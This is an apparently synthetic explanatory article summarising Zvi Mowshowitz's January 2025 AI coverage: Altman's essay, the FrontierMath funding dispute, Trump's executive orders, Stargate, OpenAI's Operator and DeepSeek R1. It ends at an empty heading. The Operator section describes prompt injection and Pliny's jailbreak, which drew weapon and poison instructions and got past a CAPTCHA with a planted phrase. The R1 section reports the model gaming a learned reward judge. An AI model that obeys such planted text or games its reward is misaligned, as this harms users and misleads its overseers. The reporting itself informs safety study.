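# Zvi Mowshowitz's AI roundups in January 2025: Trump takes office, Stargate and DeepSeek R1

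## Early January 2025: the newsletter, Altman's "Reflections" and the FrontierMath funding

Zvi Mowshowitz covers artificial intelligence at great length in his newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, and argues that the technology may cause human extinction. Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI. That month OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced the Stargate data-centre project with several partners and released Operator, an agent that works through a web browser. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called R1, and on 27 January shares in the chip maker Nvidia fell sharply. An essay by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and news about who had paid for a mathematics test drew less attention, but both raised the question of how far to trust OpenAI's statements.

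### The newsletter

Mowshowitz usually publishes five posts a week, one of them a numbered roundup of AI news. *AI #100* (2025) has 25 sections, on subjects ranging from insurance forms to Trump's first orders. Some headings recur from week to week, such as "They Took Our Jobs" and "The Quest for Sane Regulations". An entry typically opens with someone else's post from X, often with the argument in the replies, followed by Mowshowitz's response. He covers large events in separate long posts, and in *AI #100* he saved Stargate for one. Everything is free on Substack, and copies appear on LessWrong, a forum with a long history of argument about AI risk, where readers comment.

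He calls himself a journalist and warns readers that he works too quickly to check every fact. He corrects the web version after the emails go out. He also shortens and tidies quotations without marking the changes, so they are worth checking against the originals, though his excerpts from Altman's essay match Altman's text.

The January posts that matter most for these two stories are:

- Week of 5 January: *OpenAI #10: Reflections*, his reply to Altman
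- 16 January: *AI #99: Farewell to Biden*
- 23 January: *AI #100: Meet the New Boss*

A few terms recur throughout the roundups. Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its reasoning at length before it answers; OpenAI's o1 was the first large one, and o3 was its successor. A model has open weights if anyone can download its trained parameters, run it and modify it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches humans across most cognitive work, and superintelligence means AI well beyond that.

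### What he believed when the month began

Mowshowitz took short timelines to AGI seriously but did not commit to a date. In *AI #100* he complained that economists argue about the effects of AI as if its abilities will stop improving. Even if they did, he expected existing tools to add more than one percentage point to annual growth for a decade. The prospect of AI replacing all human work scared him, but he was relaxed about partial automation. If AI took over 30 per cent of current tasks by 2030 and then stopped, he thought society would be far richer and close to full employment again by 2035.

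Mowshowitz explained why in *AI #99* by responding to an argument he partly accepted. The economic argument, which he took from the writer Maxwell Tabarrok, is that chips and electricity will always be scarce, so AI systems will concentrate on what they do best and people will still find something to sell. Mowshowitz agreed that human labour would then keep some value, but argued that wages could still fall below what it costs to keep a person alive, especially if AI competes for the same land and energy. He pointed out that the number of horses collapsed once they cost more to keep than their work was worth.

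Mowshowitz supported regulation selectively. He had backed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models, which the governor vetoed in 2024. But he also thought AI could not speed up drug development five- or tenfold without "a regulatory revolution" in how authorities approve medicines. He responded to Biden's parting plan for AI data centres on federal land with a sarcastic "good luck with that", and described the other parting measure, new chip export rules, as an attempt to actually keep compute from China. He says he avoids heavily political subjects where he can.

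His view of extinction risk comes out most clearly in his reply to Altman.

### Altman's "Reflections"

Altman posted the essay *Reflections* on his personal blog on 5 January to mark ChatGPT's second anniversary, a little late (VentureBeat, 2025). He wrote that OpenAI was now sure it could build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" (Altman, 2025). He added that the first AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, might "join the workforce" in 2025 and change what companies produce. He also wrote that OpenAI was beginning to aim beyond AGI to superintelligence.

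Altman's claims were less definite than the headlines suggested. He used "may" in the sentence about agents, and VentureBeat noted that he gave no timeline for AGI. The phrase "traditionally understood" is also imprecise, because OpenAI has used more than one definition of AGI. The one VentureBeat quoted, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", doesn't require the system to work by itself, but the one Time gave does: "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

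In *OpenAI #10*, Mowshowitz summarized OpenAI as predicting AI workers in earnest that year, full AGI not long after, and superintelligence shortly after that. Altman's own wording was more hedged. Mowshowitz's main point, which doesn't depend on the dates, was that the head of a leading AI company had published his intention to build superintelligence, and that readers should treat it as a plan and ask what they were going to do about it.

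He was more reserved about rumours. OpenAI employees had been posting teasers that some fans took as a sign of finished AGI, and Fortune (2025) reported that by 20 January Altman was telling fans to cut their expectations a hundredfold. Three days later Mowshowitz mentioned talk of a breakthrough on "PhD level SuperAgents" and said only that everyone would have to wait and see. Altman had also scheduled a closed briefing for US officials, which Mowshowitz thought was simply sensible with a new administration in place and o3 close to release. In *AI #99*, he made a modest prediction about agents, that during 2025 Gmail would offer to arrange meetings for its users, or at least draft the emails. He said he would want to rethink if nothing like this had arrived by the end of the year.

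Mowshowitz was angry that the essay contained so little about danger. Altman wrote that the best way to make AI safe is to release it gradually, so that society can adapt and developers can learn from experience, and that OpenAI should lead in safety research. In an interview with Bloomberg published around the same time, he said the only appropriate way to address even the long-term risks was "to ship product and learn".

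Mowshowitz partly agreed. He guessed that gradual release had so far done more good than harm for safety, even though it speeds up the race between companies and lets people get used to each step without noticing how far they have come. He disagreed with Altman about superintelligence. Gradual release works when developers can find a fault in a current system, fix it and apply the lesson to later ones. Mowshowitz did not believe that the problem of making a superintelligent system do what people want would appear in weaker systems early enough for developers to react. The disagreement depends entirely on that belief, which he stated in this post without arguing for it. He added that even if Altman were right about the method, OpenAI had given nobody reason to think it would apply it seriously.

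Much of the post, like that last charge, is about trust. In November 2023 OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. He was back within days, and most of the directors left. In the essay Altman recalled the surprise video call in a Las Vegas hotel room and described the affair as "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included". Mowshowitz thought this "about as good a statement as one could expect Altman to make". He also liked Altman's remark to Bloomberg that the old board had acted from real conviction. But he rejected the claim that OpenAI had come out of it with stronger governance.

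Mowshowitz also disputed some of what Altman said in the interview. Altman accused the board of "real deception" because, he said, it had assured him all weekend that he was coming back and then named Emmett Shear chief executive on Sunday night. By Mowshowitz's account, Altman had set the board public deadlines and demanded that every director resign. The directors could not meet his terms and faced the collapse of the company, so they appointed a temporary chief executive who was willing to help him return.

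Altman also conceded that he had tried to remove some of the directors, and that they had resented how he went about it. Mowshowitz considered this the central issue. He thought Altman had probably lied to directors about one another to build a majority, and he dismissed Altman's denial that he had been sneaky. The allegation of lying is an inference from earlier accounts, and the post adds no new evidence for it.

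Mowshowitz also disputed two of Altman's claims about OpenAI's past. Altman attributed the loss of senior staff to the turnover of a fast-growing company. Mowshowitz replied that ordinary turnover does not explain the departure of almost all of OpenAI's high-level safety researchers. Altman also told Bloomberg that the pitch to early recruits was "just come build AGI". Mowshowitz cited leaked documents and the reports of former employees to argue that the pitch had included building it safely, inside a non-profit, before Google DeepMind could.

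### Who paid for FrontierMath

Two weeks later he had another reason to distrust the company. The research organisation Epoch AI had launched FrontierMath, a benchmark, or fixed set of test problems for comparing AI models, on 8 November 2024. The problems were new and kept unpublished so that they could not have appeared in any model's training data. About a quarter were at the level of olympiads and top undergraduate competitions, half needed serious graduate training and the remaining quarter were close to research level. No model then solved more than 2 per cent of the problems, and the mathematician Terence Tao expected them to "resist AIs for several years at least".

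On 20 December OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25.2 per cent of FrontierMath's problems at the first attempt. Mowshowitz collected the reactions in *o3, Oh My*. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, had not expected that score until the end of 2025. Nat McAleese of OpenAI named FrontierMath as one of two tests "strongly guaranteed uncontaminated", meaning that o3 could not have seen the questions. Mowshowitz examined a complaint that the other test, ARC-AGI, was contaminated and found it weak. Like nearly everyone else, he accepted the FrontierMath score without raising that concern.

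A new version of the FrontierMath paper appeared on the day of the o3 announcement, with a line thanking OpenAI for its support. Few people noticed, and *AI #99*, on 16 January, has no section on the subject. Then a contractor who had worked on the benchmark posted *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* on LessWrong under the name Meemi. Meemi wrote that Epoch had told the mathematicians to keep their problems off email and shared editing sites and to sign confidentiality agreements, but had not actively told them that OpenAI was funding the benchmark. Many had assumed that only Epoch would hold the questions and run the test. Fortune (2025) reported the story on 21 January.

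Besiroglu apologised. He said that Epoch's contract had barred it from revealing the source of the money until around o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Some contributors had heard that an AI lab was involved, but Epoch had not systematically told them which one. He confirmed that OpenAI had a large share of the problems and solutions, with a "verbal agreement" not to train on them.

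Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gave the terms of the deal with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. It could see every question and every solution except the solutions to 50 problems, which Epoch would withhold. Epoch could test any company's model on the problems but needed OpenAI's written permission to share them with anyone else. The clarification also weakened Besiroglu's defence. The contract barred Epoch from publicly naming OpenAI, but Epoch could have told contributors that an AI company was the sponsor and did not.

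The protected set of 50 problems did not yet exist, either. Besiroglu's first reply suggested that it did, but commenters found a Reddit post by Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, saying that his team was still developing it. Epoch told Mowshowitz that it had delivered around 200 problems in early December and had not yet chosen the 50. So nobody outside OpenAI had checked the 25 per cent score. Glazer personally believed it, but said that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test.

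Several commenters on LessWrong pointed out that a promise not to train on the problems would still let a company use them to improve its models. A company that holds the questions and answers can build many small variants of a model, score each one and keep the changes that raise the score. Rivals could not do this, because they had to ask Epoch for each test. Some contributors objected for a different reason. They feared advanced AI, thought they were helping to build a warning system, and would not have knowingly given OpenAI a target. Others were untroubled, including Daniel Litt, a mathematician who wrote one of the questions and did not feel misled.

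In *AI #100*, Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI was "up to its old tricks again". He called the verbal agreement a pinky promise and presumed that the company was tuning its models against the results anyway. He acknowledged that partial access with a protected set was much better than full access. He judged OpenAI's motives less harshly than some of the people he quoted. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, thought that the o3 presentation looked rigged. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that AI could cause human extinction, suspected that OpenAI gains from hiding complications that its critics and supporters can then fight over. Mowshowitz thought this explanation was too clever. He guessed, plausibly but without inside evidence, that OpenAI imposes secrecy on all its data suppliers by habit and that it never occurred to anyone there that this might be a problem.

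The score turned out to mean less than it had seemed to in December. Glazer had at first expected a model that scored 25 per cent to win an easy gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, written in a personal capacity by a European AI Office employee who had been just as alarmed, concludes that both of them read too much into the score. The employee changed their mind once the smaller o3-mini was available and scored 20 per cent. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and got about 10 per cent. The lower score doesn't prove cheating, because the released model differed from the one demonstrated, and Epoch used a different selection of problems and possibly far less compute. Epoch has since corrected errors in 42 per cent of the problems, which raised models' scores but left their ranking broadly the same, according to Backlist's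 *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

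## 20 to 24 January: the revoked executive order, Stargate and Operator

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January, within hours of taking office. He announced Stargate the next day and signed a replacement order on 23 January, the day OpenAI released Operator. Mowshowitz gave the revoked order only one paragraph in *AI #100*, which concerned the federal rule he most wanted to keep.

### The revoked order

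Biden had signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. Much of it directed federal agencies to study the effects of AI on workplaces, schools, cybersecurity and public benefits. Section 4.2 also put duties on companies (Federal Register, 2023). It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents power over industry for national defence.

Any company building a large enough model had to tell the government about its current and planned training runs. It also had to report who held the model's weights, how it protected them from theft, and how the model did in red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour. Those reports had to include any results on biological weapons, software flaws, influence campaigns and the model's ability to copy itself.

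Until the Commerce Department set its own thresholds, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report the clusters' location and computing power. A cluster at that threshold, running at its maximum, would take about twelve days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Section 4.2 required only reporting and gave the government no power to stop a training run or a release.

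Revoking the order changed little in most of the areas it covered, because the agencies had already done the work. The exception was the reporting requirement, which Fortune (2025) described as a major piece of the order that was still in force until Trump's first day. Axios (2025) reported that the duty to share safety-test results was "now gone". The Commerce Department was also preparing a permanent reporting rule, but the law firm Mintz (2025) pointed out that Trump's advisers could leave it unfinished.

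The replacement, the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". It instructs officials but doesn't replace the old order's reporting duty. Gilbert (2025), in *Executive Order*, summarised the main task as reviewing existing policies and changing or cancelling those that hold back American AI. Officials also had 180 days to write an action plan. The Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* lists the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, a post held by the venture capitalist David Sacks, among those responsible for the plan. Eric Gastfriend, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told O'Brien and Parvini (2025) that the new order was a "placeholder" and that agencies had frozen their work on Biden's AI policies as soon as Trump revoked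 the old order.

Mowshowitz knew that revoking an order does not by itself undo rules that agencies have already made under it. He hoped the compute threshold, which he called the part that "matters most", would survive for that reason, but he had seen several people say that this was exactly the part that would not. If they were right, he wrote, the country would need state laws that much more, and he would consider the argument for leaving AI to the federal government tested and refuted. Opponents of SB 1047 had made that argument months earlier.

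In his post on R1 the same week, Mowshowitz called transparency into the large labs and their training runs "domestic job one", though he allowed that some people might put security first. This was partly because he did not think Washington would accept anything stronger until the evidence of danger was clearer to people in power. He thought gathering information was achievable and could produce that evidence.

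Sacks, however, wrote after R1 appeared that Trump had been right to rescind the order because it "hamstrung" American AI companies while China would never do the same to its own. Mowshowitz replied that Sacks was deeply confused about what the provisions did. On section 4.2, at least, Mowshowitz had the stronger argument. Reports take staff time and can expose trade secrets, but the threshold exempted nearly every developer and nobody had to wait for approval. Sacks could have raised the serious objection that reporting is a first step towards licensing, but he instead claimed that the order had already done harm and gave no example.

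Mowshowitz took "some small comfort" from Trump's explanation, which was all about wokeness, because if that was Trump's only complaint, he might not object to safety testing. The explanation seems less reassuring in retrospect, since the reporting duty lapsed whatever Trump disliked about the order, and CIO Dive later wrote that he had called the requirement to submit safety tests overly burdensome and bad for innovation. In *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, Mowshowitz judged the action plan far better than he had expected and much better than its rhetoric, though he had some worry about how officials would apply the language on bias.

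Federal rules on access to frontier models, the most capable ones, are now formally voluntary. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, lets developers give the government up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners get it, and authorises no compulsory licensing. Ten days later, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

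CIO Dive called the June order a "striking about-face" and attributed it to Mythos, an Anthropic model whose debut alarmed the White House. The Week's *AI* credits Sacks's advice for the earlier repeal. Industry still won concessions. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) describes a draft that would have given the government 90 days. The order also doesn't restore what Mowshowitz wanted back. Officials decide which models it covers by testing their hacking ability, so they learn nothing from it about a training run in progress. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part.

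### Stargate

Trump announced Stargate at the White House on 21 January. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) described a new company that "intends to invest" $500 billion over four years in American data centres for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion immediately. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations. SoftBank's head, Masayoshi Son, became chairman. Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, were the other initial investors, and none of the money was to come from the government. Construction had already begun in Texas.

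In *Stargate AI-1*, Mowshowitz first noted that the company had said only that it "intends" to invest $500 billion. "Intends is not a strong word," he wrote, and the company might not have the money. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and then started a rival, replied to the announcement that the partners "don't actually have the money" and that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. Altman told him he was wrong and invited him to visit the first site. Musk went on to call Altman a liar because Altman had told Congress he took no compensation from OpenAI and then, according to Musk, wanted $10 billion. Mowshowitz thought Musk had a point about the compensation, but that neither man looked good in the exchange.

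A CNBC reporter asked Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, whether the money for Stargate existed. "I'm good for my $80 billion," he said, referring to Microsoft's own data-centre budget for the year. Mowshowitz had no doubt that companies like Microsoft and Nvidia, both technology partners in Stargate, could together come up with such sums. But SoftBank was responsible for Stargate's funding, and a building site in Texas was no evidence about SoftBank's finances. He quoted a post claiming that SoftBank and OpenAI would each put in $15 billion and seek the rest from investors and lenders. He presumed that SoftBank expected to raise the money and that the announcement itself would help. His view was therefore close to Musk's on how much SoftBank had in January, but closer to Altman's on whether it would raise the rest.

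Mowshowitz did not think Stargate's $500 billion was a sea change. He pointed out that Microsoft was spending $80 billion a year, or $400 billion over five years, and said he would bet on the real total passing $500 billion as the budget grew. But Stargate's money was to be spent over four years, and Microsoft would spend only $320 billion in that time at the same rate. Starting from $80 billion, Microsoft would have to raise its spending by about 11 per cent a year to reach $500 billion in five years, and by about 31 per cent a year to reach it in four. Only a little over half of Microsoft's money was going to sites in the United States, while all of Stargate's was. Mowshowitz acknowledged that Microsoft builds for all its customers, while Stargate was for OpenAI alone.

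His broader point still holds after the correction. The two budgets are of the same order of magnitude, and Epoch AI's forecasts of how far training could scale by 2030 already implied investment this large. One of the people he quoted objected that Microsoft's spending was also wildly abnormal. That is a fair objection to using Microsoft's spending as evidence that Stargate was ordinary, but it also supports the idea that a historic build-out was under way before Trump announced Stargate.

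Mowshowitz also asked why investors would spend $500 billion on computers for OpenAI when he put the company's valuation at about $170 billion. One answer was that the suppliers of compute would make the profits and OpenAI would barely break even. He found this possible but strange, since a successful OpenAI should gain a great deal from growing larger. He preferred the explanation that the $170 billion covered only the part of OpenAI that outsiders could invest in, while the non-profit that controlled the company owned most of the gains if it did extremely well. If so, he wrote, Altman's plan to turn OpenAI into a for-profit company was a candidate for "the largest theft in the history of the world".

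The argument is clever but relies on a lot of guesswork. A valuation is a current price, while the partners could spread Stargate's spending over four years and stop if demand disappointed. Investors may also have priced in the conversion already, in which case the $170 billion included some of the upside he assigned to the non-profit. He had better grounds for asking what Altman had given up to loosen the Microsoft partnership, because Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and kept only a right of first refusal under the new terms.

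Many of the people Mowshowitz quoted thought Trump had nothing to do with Stargate. The money was private, the builders were already at work, and Trump had a record of announcing projects that were already in progress. One of them called it a brazen lie when Altman told Trump that "we couldn't do this without you". Mowshowitz shared their low opinion of Altman's honesty but disagreed about Trump. He argued that building AI infrastructure in America takes demand, money and permission. OpenAI had the demand and was on its way to having the money, and Trump could supply the permission. Trump had already signed orders exempting power plants and transmission lines from environmental reviews, and *White House Orders Muscular AI Policy* likewise linked Stargate to his declaration of an energy emergency and the easing of rules for energy projects on federal land.

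Mowshowitz also believed Son's story that he had offered Trump $100 billion in December, Trump had asked for $200 billion, and Son had come back with $500 billion. Mowshowitz conceded that Son had every reason to flatter a new president, but the story fits Mowshowitz's claim that Trump affected the project's size and its chances of getting built. The work in Texas shows only that the project had started without Trump.

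Mowshowitz worried most about what the computers were for. In 2023 OpenAI had promised a fifth of its compute to research on controlling superintelligence. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received it, and that July, after five senators wrote to ask, Altman renewed the commitment. When someone asked an OpenAI researcher known as Roon to push for a share of Stargate, Roon answered that he would do his part. "So that's a no, then," Mowshowitz wrote. OpenAI's record gave him good reason to expect a no, although Stargate did not break the 2023 promise, which, read strictly, covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by that date.

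He also recalled Altman's older argument that building AGI soon was safer because delay would let spare compute accumulate and make the eventual jump in capabilities more abrupt. That argument is hard to reconcile with ordering half a trillion dollars' worth of compute. Mowshowitz ended close to despair. Given Stargate, the talk of a race from every side and the new competition from DeepSeek, he saw companies hurrying to build smarter-than-human AI with "essentially zero margin" for getting it right. He treated everyone dying as the obvious default outcome and did not argue for that claim in the post.

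By September 2025 OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had chosen five more American sites. OpenAI said the plans came to nearly seven gigawatts of capacity and more than $400 billion over three years. It was already using part of the first campus, in Abilene, Texas, but the $400 billion was still mostly a statement of intent, so Mowshowitz's warning about the verb applied to it too.

### Operator

OpenAI released Operator on 23 January to subscribers on its most expensive plan. Mowshowitz devoted a post to it the following week, which he opened by remarking that nobody was talking about it. A user types a request, such as to book a table for two at seven, and the agent carries it out in a web browser. It views the page through screenshots and clicks and types as a person would, so a website needs no special connection for it. OpenAI built the underlying model, Computer-Using Agent, by combining GPT-4o's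 ability to read images with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for attempts that succeed. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, found Operator much more of a product than Anthropic's earlier demonstration. Anthropic's users had to run the software on their own machines, while OpenAI hosted the browser for its users.

OpenAI reported three benchmark scores, and *Computer Use Gains Momentum* gives rivals' results for two of the tests.

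| Benchmark | What it tests | Operator's model | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | tasks across a whole computer | 38.1% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 22% |
| WebArena | tasks on websites | 58.1% | – |
| WebVoyager | tasks on websites | 87% | Kura, 87%; Google DeepMind's Mariner, 83.5% |

The companies ran their tests separately, so small differences in their scores mean little. The lead on OSWorld was large, though the model still failed more than 60% of the tasks.

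Mistakes matter more in an agent than in a chatbot, because an agent acts on them. Mowshowitz cited OpenAI's safety report, in which Operator made errors on 13 per cent of standard tasks and serious errors, such as sending an email to the wrong person, on 5 per cent. OpenAI made Operator ask before any step that the user could not undo, which cut the errors by about 90 per cent but also reduced the time saved. For email and other risky tasks, Operator would pause unless the user kept the tab open and watched. Mowshowitz wondered whether people would get round this by setting up several computers.

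Mowshowitz sorted the dangers, as OpenAI did, into harmful requests from users, errors by the model, and prompt injection, in which someone plants text on a web page to take over the agent. OpenAI said it caught most injections. Mowshowitz judged the defence "not yet robust" and told readers to be careful on sites they did not trust. A separate model also monitored Operator and paused it if something looked suspicious. Pliny, who is well known for breaking AI safeguards, soon got past these safeguards and had Operator giving instructions for Molotov cocktails and researching lethal poisons. He got it past a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots, just by typing that CAPTCHA mode was enabled. Mowshowitz still considered the risks acceptable by a wide margin, because the agent was not capable enough to do much damage.

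Mowshowitz had been too busy to test Operator himself, so he relied on other people's reports to judge how useful it was. Olivia Moore, an investor, gave it a photograph of a bill, and it did everything needed to pay except enter her card details. Dean Ball, a policy writer, asked it to book a train on Amtrak's website, and it failed. Several people replied that they usually fail at that too. A developer called Sully found that it misclicked by a few pixels and worked so slowly that writing a script was faster. After trying it once, he didn't expect to use it again. Another user got better results by having o1 write out the steps for Operator to follow.

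Mowshowitz described tools like this as passing through five stages:

1. The tool does nothing useful.
2. It works, but not using it is easier.
3. It repays some effort on certain tasks.
4. It helps without the effort.
5. It makes new things possible.

Mowshowitz put Operator at the second stage, close to the third, and expected agents to reach at least the fourth by the end of 2025. The economist Tyler Cowen had predicted that "many of us" would be using an updated version of Operator for ordinary tasks within a year. Mowshowitz agreed but narrowed the claim to a large share of people who already used language models regularly.

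A commenter replying to Cowen thought even this was too hopeful. He argued that operating a browser is slow and that nobody will trust an unpredictable system with anything important, so people will do both the easy and the important tasks themselves. Mowshowitz replied that someone ordering groceries through an agent would check the basket before paying at first, less carefully after five correct orders, and not at all by the twentieth. One of his own readers objected that checking someone else's basket is more tiring than filling your own, because you have to verify every item at once. This is a good objection to the first few orders, but whether it still applies by the twentieth depends on the error rate, which Mowshowitz was betting would fall quickly.

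In July 2025 OpenAI built Operator's abilities into ChatGPT agent, a tool that could also run code and do longer research. OpenAI closed the separate Operator site at the end of August.

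## From 20 January: what DeepSeek R1 could do, what it cost and what it made possible

DeepSeek released R1 on the day of Trump's inauguration and let anyone download the weights. Mowshowitz reviewed it that week in *On DeepSeek's r1* and called it the first serious challenge to OpenAI's o1. He was less surprised than many people, because on New Year's Eve he had written at length about V3, the model R1 was built on.

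In that earlier post, *DeepSeek v3*, he judged V3 the best open model and the best model at its price. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word), which makes it cheap to run. Its benchmark scores matched those of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet. Mowshowitz thought it was about as good as GPT-4o in practice and worse than Sonnet, partly because it came 22nd on AidanBench, a private test of whether a model can keep producing new answers that still make sense. He later wrote that V3, more than R1, should have changed people's estimate of America's lead.

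### How DeepSeek trained R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the method, which began with an experiment called R1-Zero. DeepSeek's researchers took V3 before it had been trained to chat, gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic, and had it write out its working and then an answer. They gave it no human solutions to imitate. The model made 16 attempts at each question, and a simple program marked them by comparing the answer with the known one or by running the code against test cases. The model also earned a reward for putting its working between the right tags, but nobody marked the working itself.

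An attempt's reward, r, counted only in comparison with the other attempts at the same question. The researchers calculated its advantage, A:

A = (r − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

They then updated the model so that attempts with a positive advantage became more likely and the rest less likely, and they limited how far one update could move it. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

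Over 10,400 rounds of this, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers also grew much longer, and after about round 8,000 it wrote "wait" far more often as it went back over its steps. The researchers published one such passage and called it an "aha moment" for both the model and themselves.

Mowshowitz enjoyed the passage but asked, "isn't this to be expected?" V3's training data included a vast amount of text in which people check their work and try another approach, and the training rewarded whatever led to right answers, so he thought these techniques were bound to appear. He had the same reaction to people who are shocked when a model deceives someone, since deception is also common in human writing and often works. The researchers also acknowledge that V3's training data contained a lot of written reasoning, which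 gave reinforcement learning plausible attempts to choose from. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, told Science News, in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, that it was premature to draw conclusions about what goes on inside the model.

Mowshowitz had less support for his claim that R1 was "evaluating itself" and that this raised the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors with little human help. A fixed program scored R1-Zero's answers. V3 did judge some answers in later stages, but when the researchers trained against a learned judge of helpfulness, the model found ways to raise its score while getting worse at programming. They used such judges only for the last few hundred training steps. The self-improvement loop he feared was therefore much weaker wherever no program could check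 the answers.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, the researchers started again from V3 and trained it on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. They repeated the reinforcement learning with an extra reward for staying in one language, and kept the resulting model's correct answers. They added examples of writing, translation and similar tasks to these answers, trained V3 on the full set of about 800,000 examples, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning that also covered helpfulness and harmlessness. Mowshowitz noticed that honesty, which developers usually list with those two, was missing, and expected this to cause trouble.

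The later stages mostly made the model easier to use. Its AIME score rose only from 77.9 to 79.8 per cent, while its score on an instruction-following test rose from 46.6 to 83.3 per cent.

DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples to train six smaller models, built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. One developer told a user that a well-equipped laptop could easily run the 32-billion-parameter version.

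### "A notch below o1"

DeepSeek claimed that R1 performed comparably to o1. Mowshowitz thought R1's answers were "a notch below o1", and that o1 Pro, the version that spends more computing power on each answer, was further ahead of R1. DeepSeek's comparison, which uses OpenAI's published scores for o1, gives some support to both views.

| Benchmark | What it tests | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | competition mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% |
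| Codeforces | competitive programming (rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Aider-Polyglot | editing code | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA | short factual questions | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 matched o1 at competition mathematics but scored lower on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. Several people had said that o1 had better world knowledge, and this gap suggests they were right, though Mowshowitz had not yet seen an example himself.

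He also quoted results from PlanBench, a test of planning. R1 solved 96.6 per cent of the problems in Blocksworld, a set of block-stacking problems, but only 39.8 per cent in a version that disguises the same problems with unfamiliar words. The drop suggests that R1 relied heavily on familiar wording. The tester found R1 about equal to o1-preview, an earlier and weaker model than o1, so these results don't show how R1 compared with o1 itself.

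R1 failed when Mowshowitz tested it on a puzzle about a game for three people. Each names a whole number, and the smallest number that nobody else has named wins. If all three name the same number, the winner is chosen at random. The task is to find a strategy that leaves nobody with a reason to change. For positive whole numbers, one answer is that everyone names 1 half the time, 2 a quarter of the time, 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. Another user had reported that R1 solved the puzzle while o1 Pro failed three times. In Mowshowitz's trial, R1 guessed correctly that the probabilities fall exponentially but couldn't work out why. It drifted briefly into Chinese and gave a wrong answer, and two further prompts did not help. Because the two users got different results from R1 on the same puzzle, a single trial is weak evidence of its ability.

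Many people rated R1 higher than Mowshowitz did. One tester found that it beat o1-preview on his private benchmark, and the physicist Steve Hsu said it was the first model to get all of his simple questions right. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, congratulated DeepSeek on "an o1-level reasoning model". Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wrote that China had "roughly caught up", a claim Mowshowitz rejected. But Teortaxes, a pseudonymous commentator and one of DeepSeek's keenest admirers, agreed that o1 was clearly ahead, and found that in long conversations R1 confused its own earlier statements with the user's.

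People disagreed most sharply about R1's fiction. One user called it "AGI-level", and another put R1 in the top 5 per cent of writers. Yudkowsky found the fiction unreadable. Mowshowitz agreed, saying "That's still slop," though he admitted that he has no idea how to write fiction himself. A reader was kinder, saying that R1 had horrible taste but other models had none.

Mowshowitz most liked R1's chain of thought, the written reasoning that R1 displays and o1 hid. "Read the chain of thought. Leave the output," he advised. He could see from it how R1 had understood a question and correct his prompt. It also looked so much like an ordinary person thinking that he tentatively doubted whether more computing power alone would take the method much further. This was weak evidence, as he half admitted, because a long chain of ordinary steps can still reach a new conclusion.

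DeepSeek's website would start to answer a question about Tiananmen Square and then delete the answer. People who ran the model on their own machines generally got a reasonable answer. Mowshowitz concluded that training had left some bias in the model, but DeepSeek did most of the censoring with a separate layer on top. He thought this made sense for DeepSeek, since training one falsehood into a model tends to cause errors elsewhere. One tester disagreed and reported many refusals from three of the distilled models. Two of those were built on Meta's Llama, so their refusals probably came from DeepSeek's training examples.

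### What it cost to run

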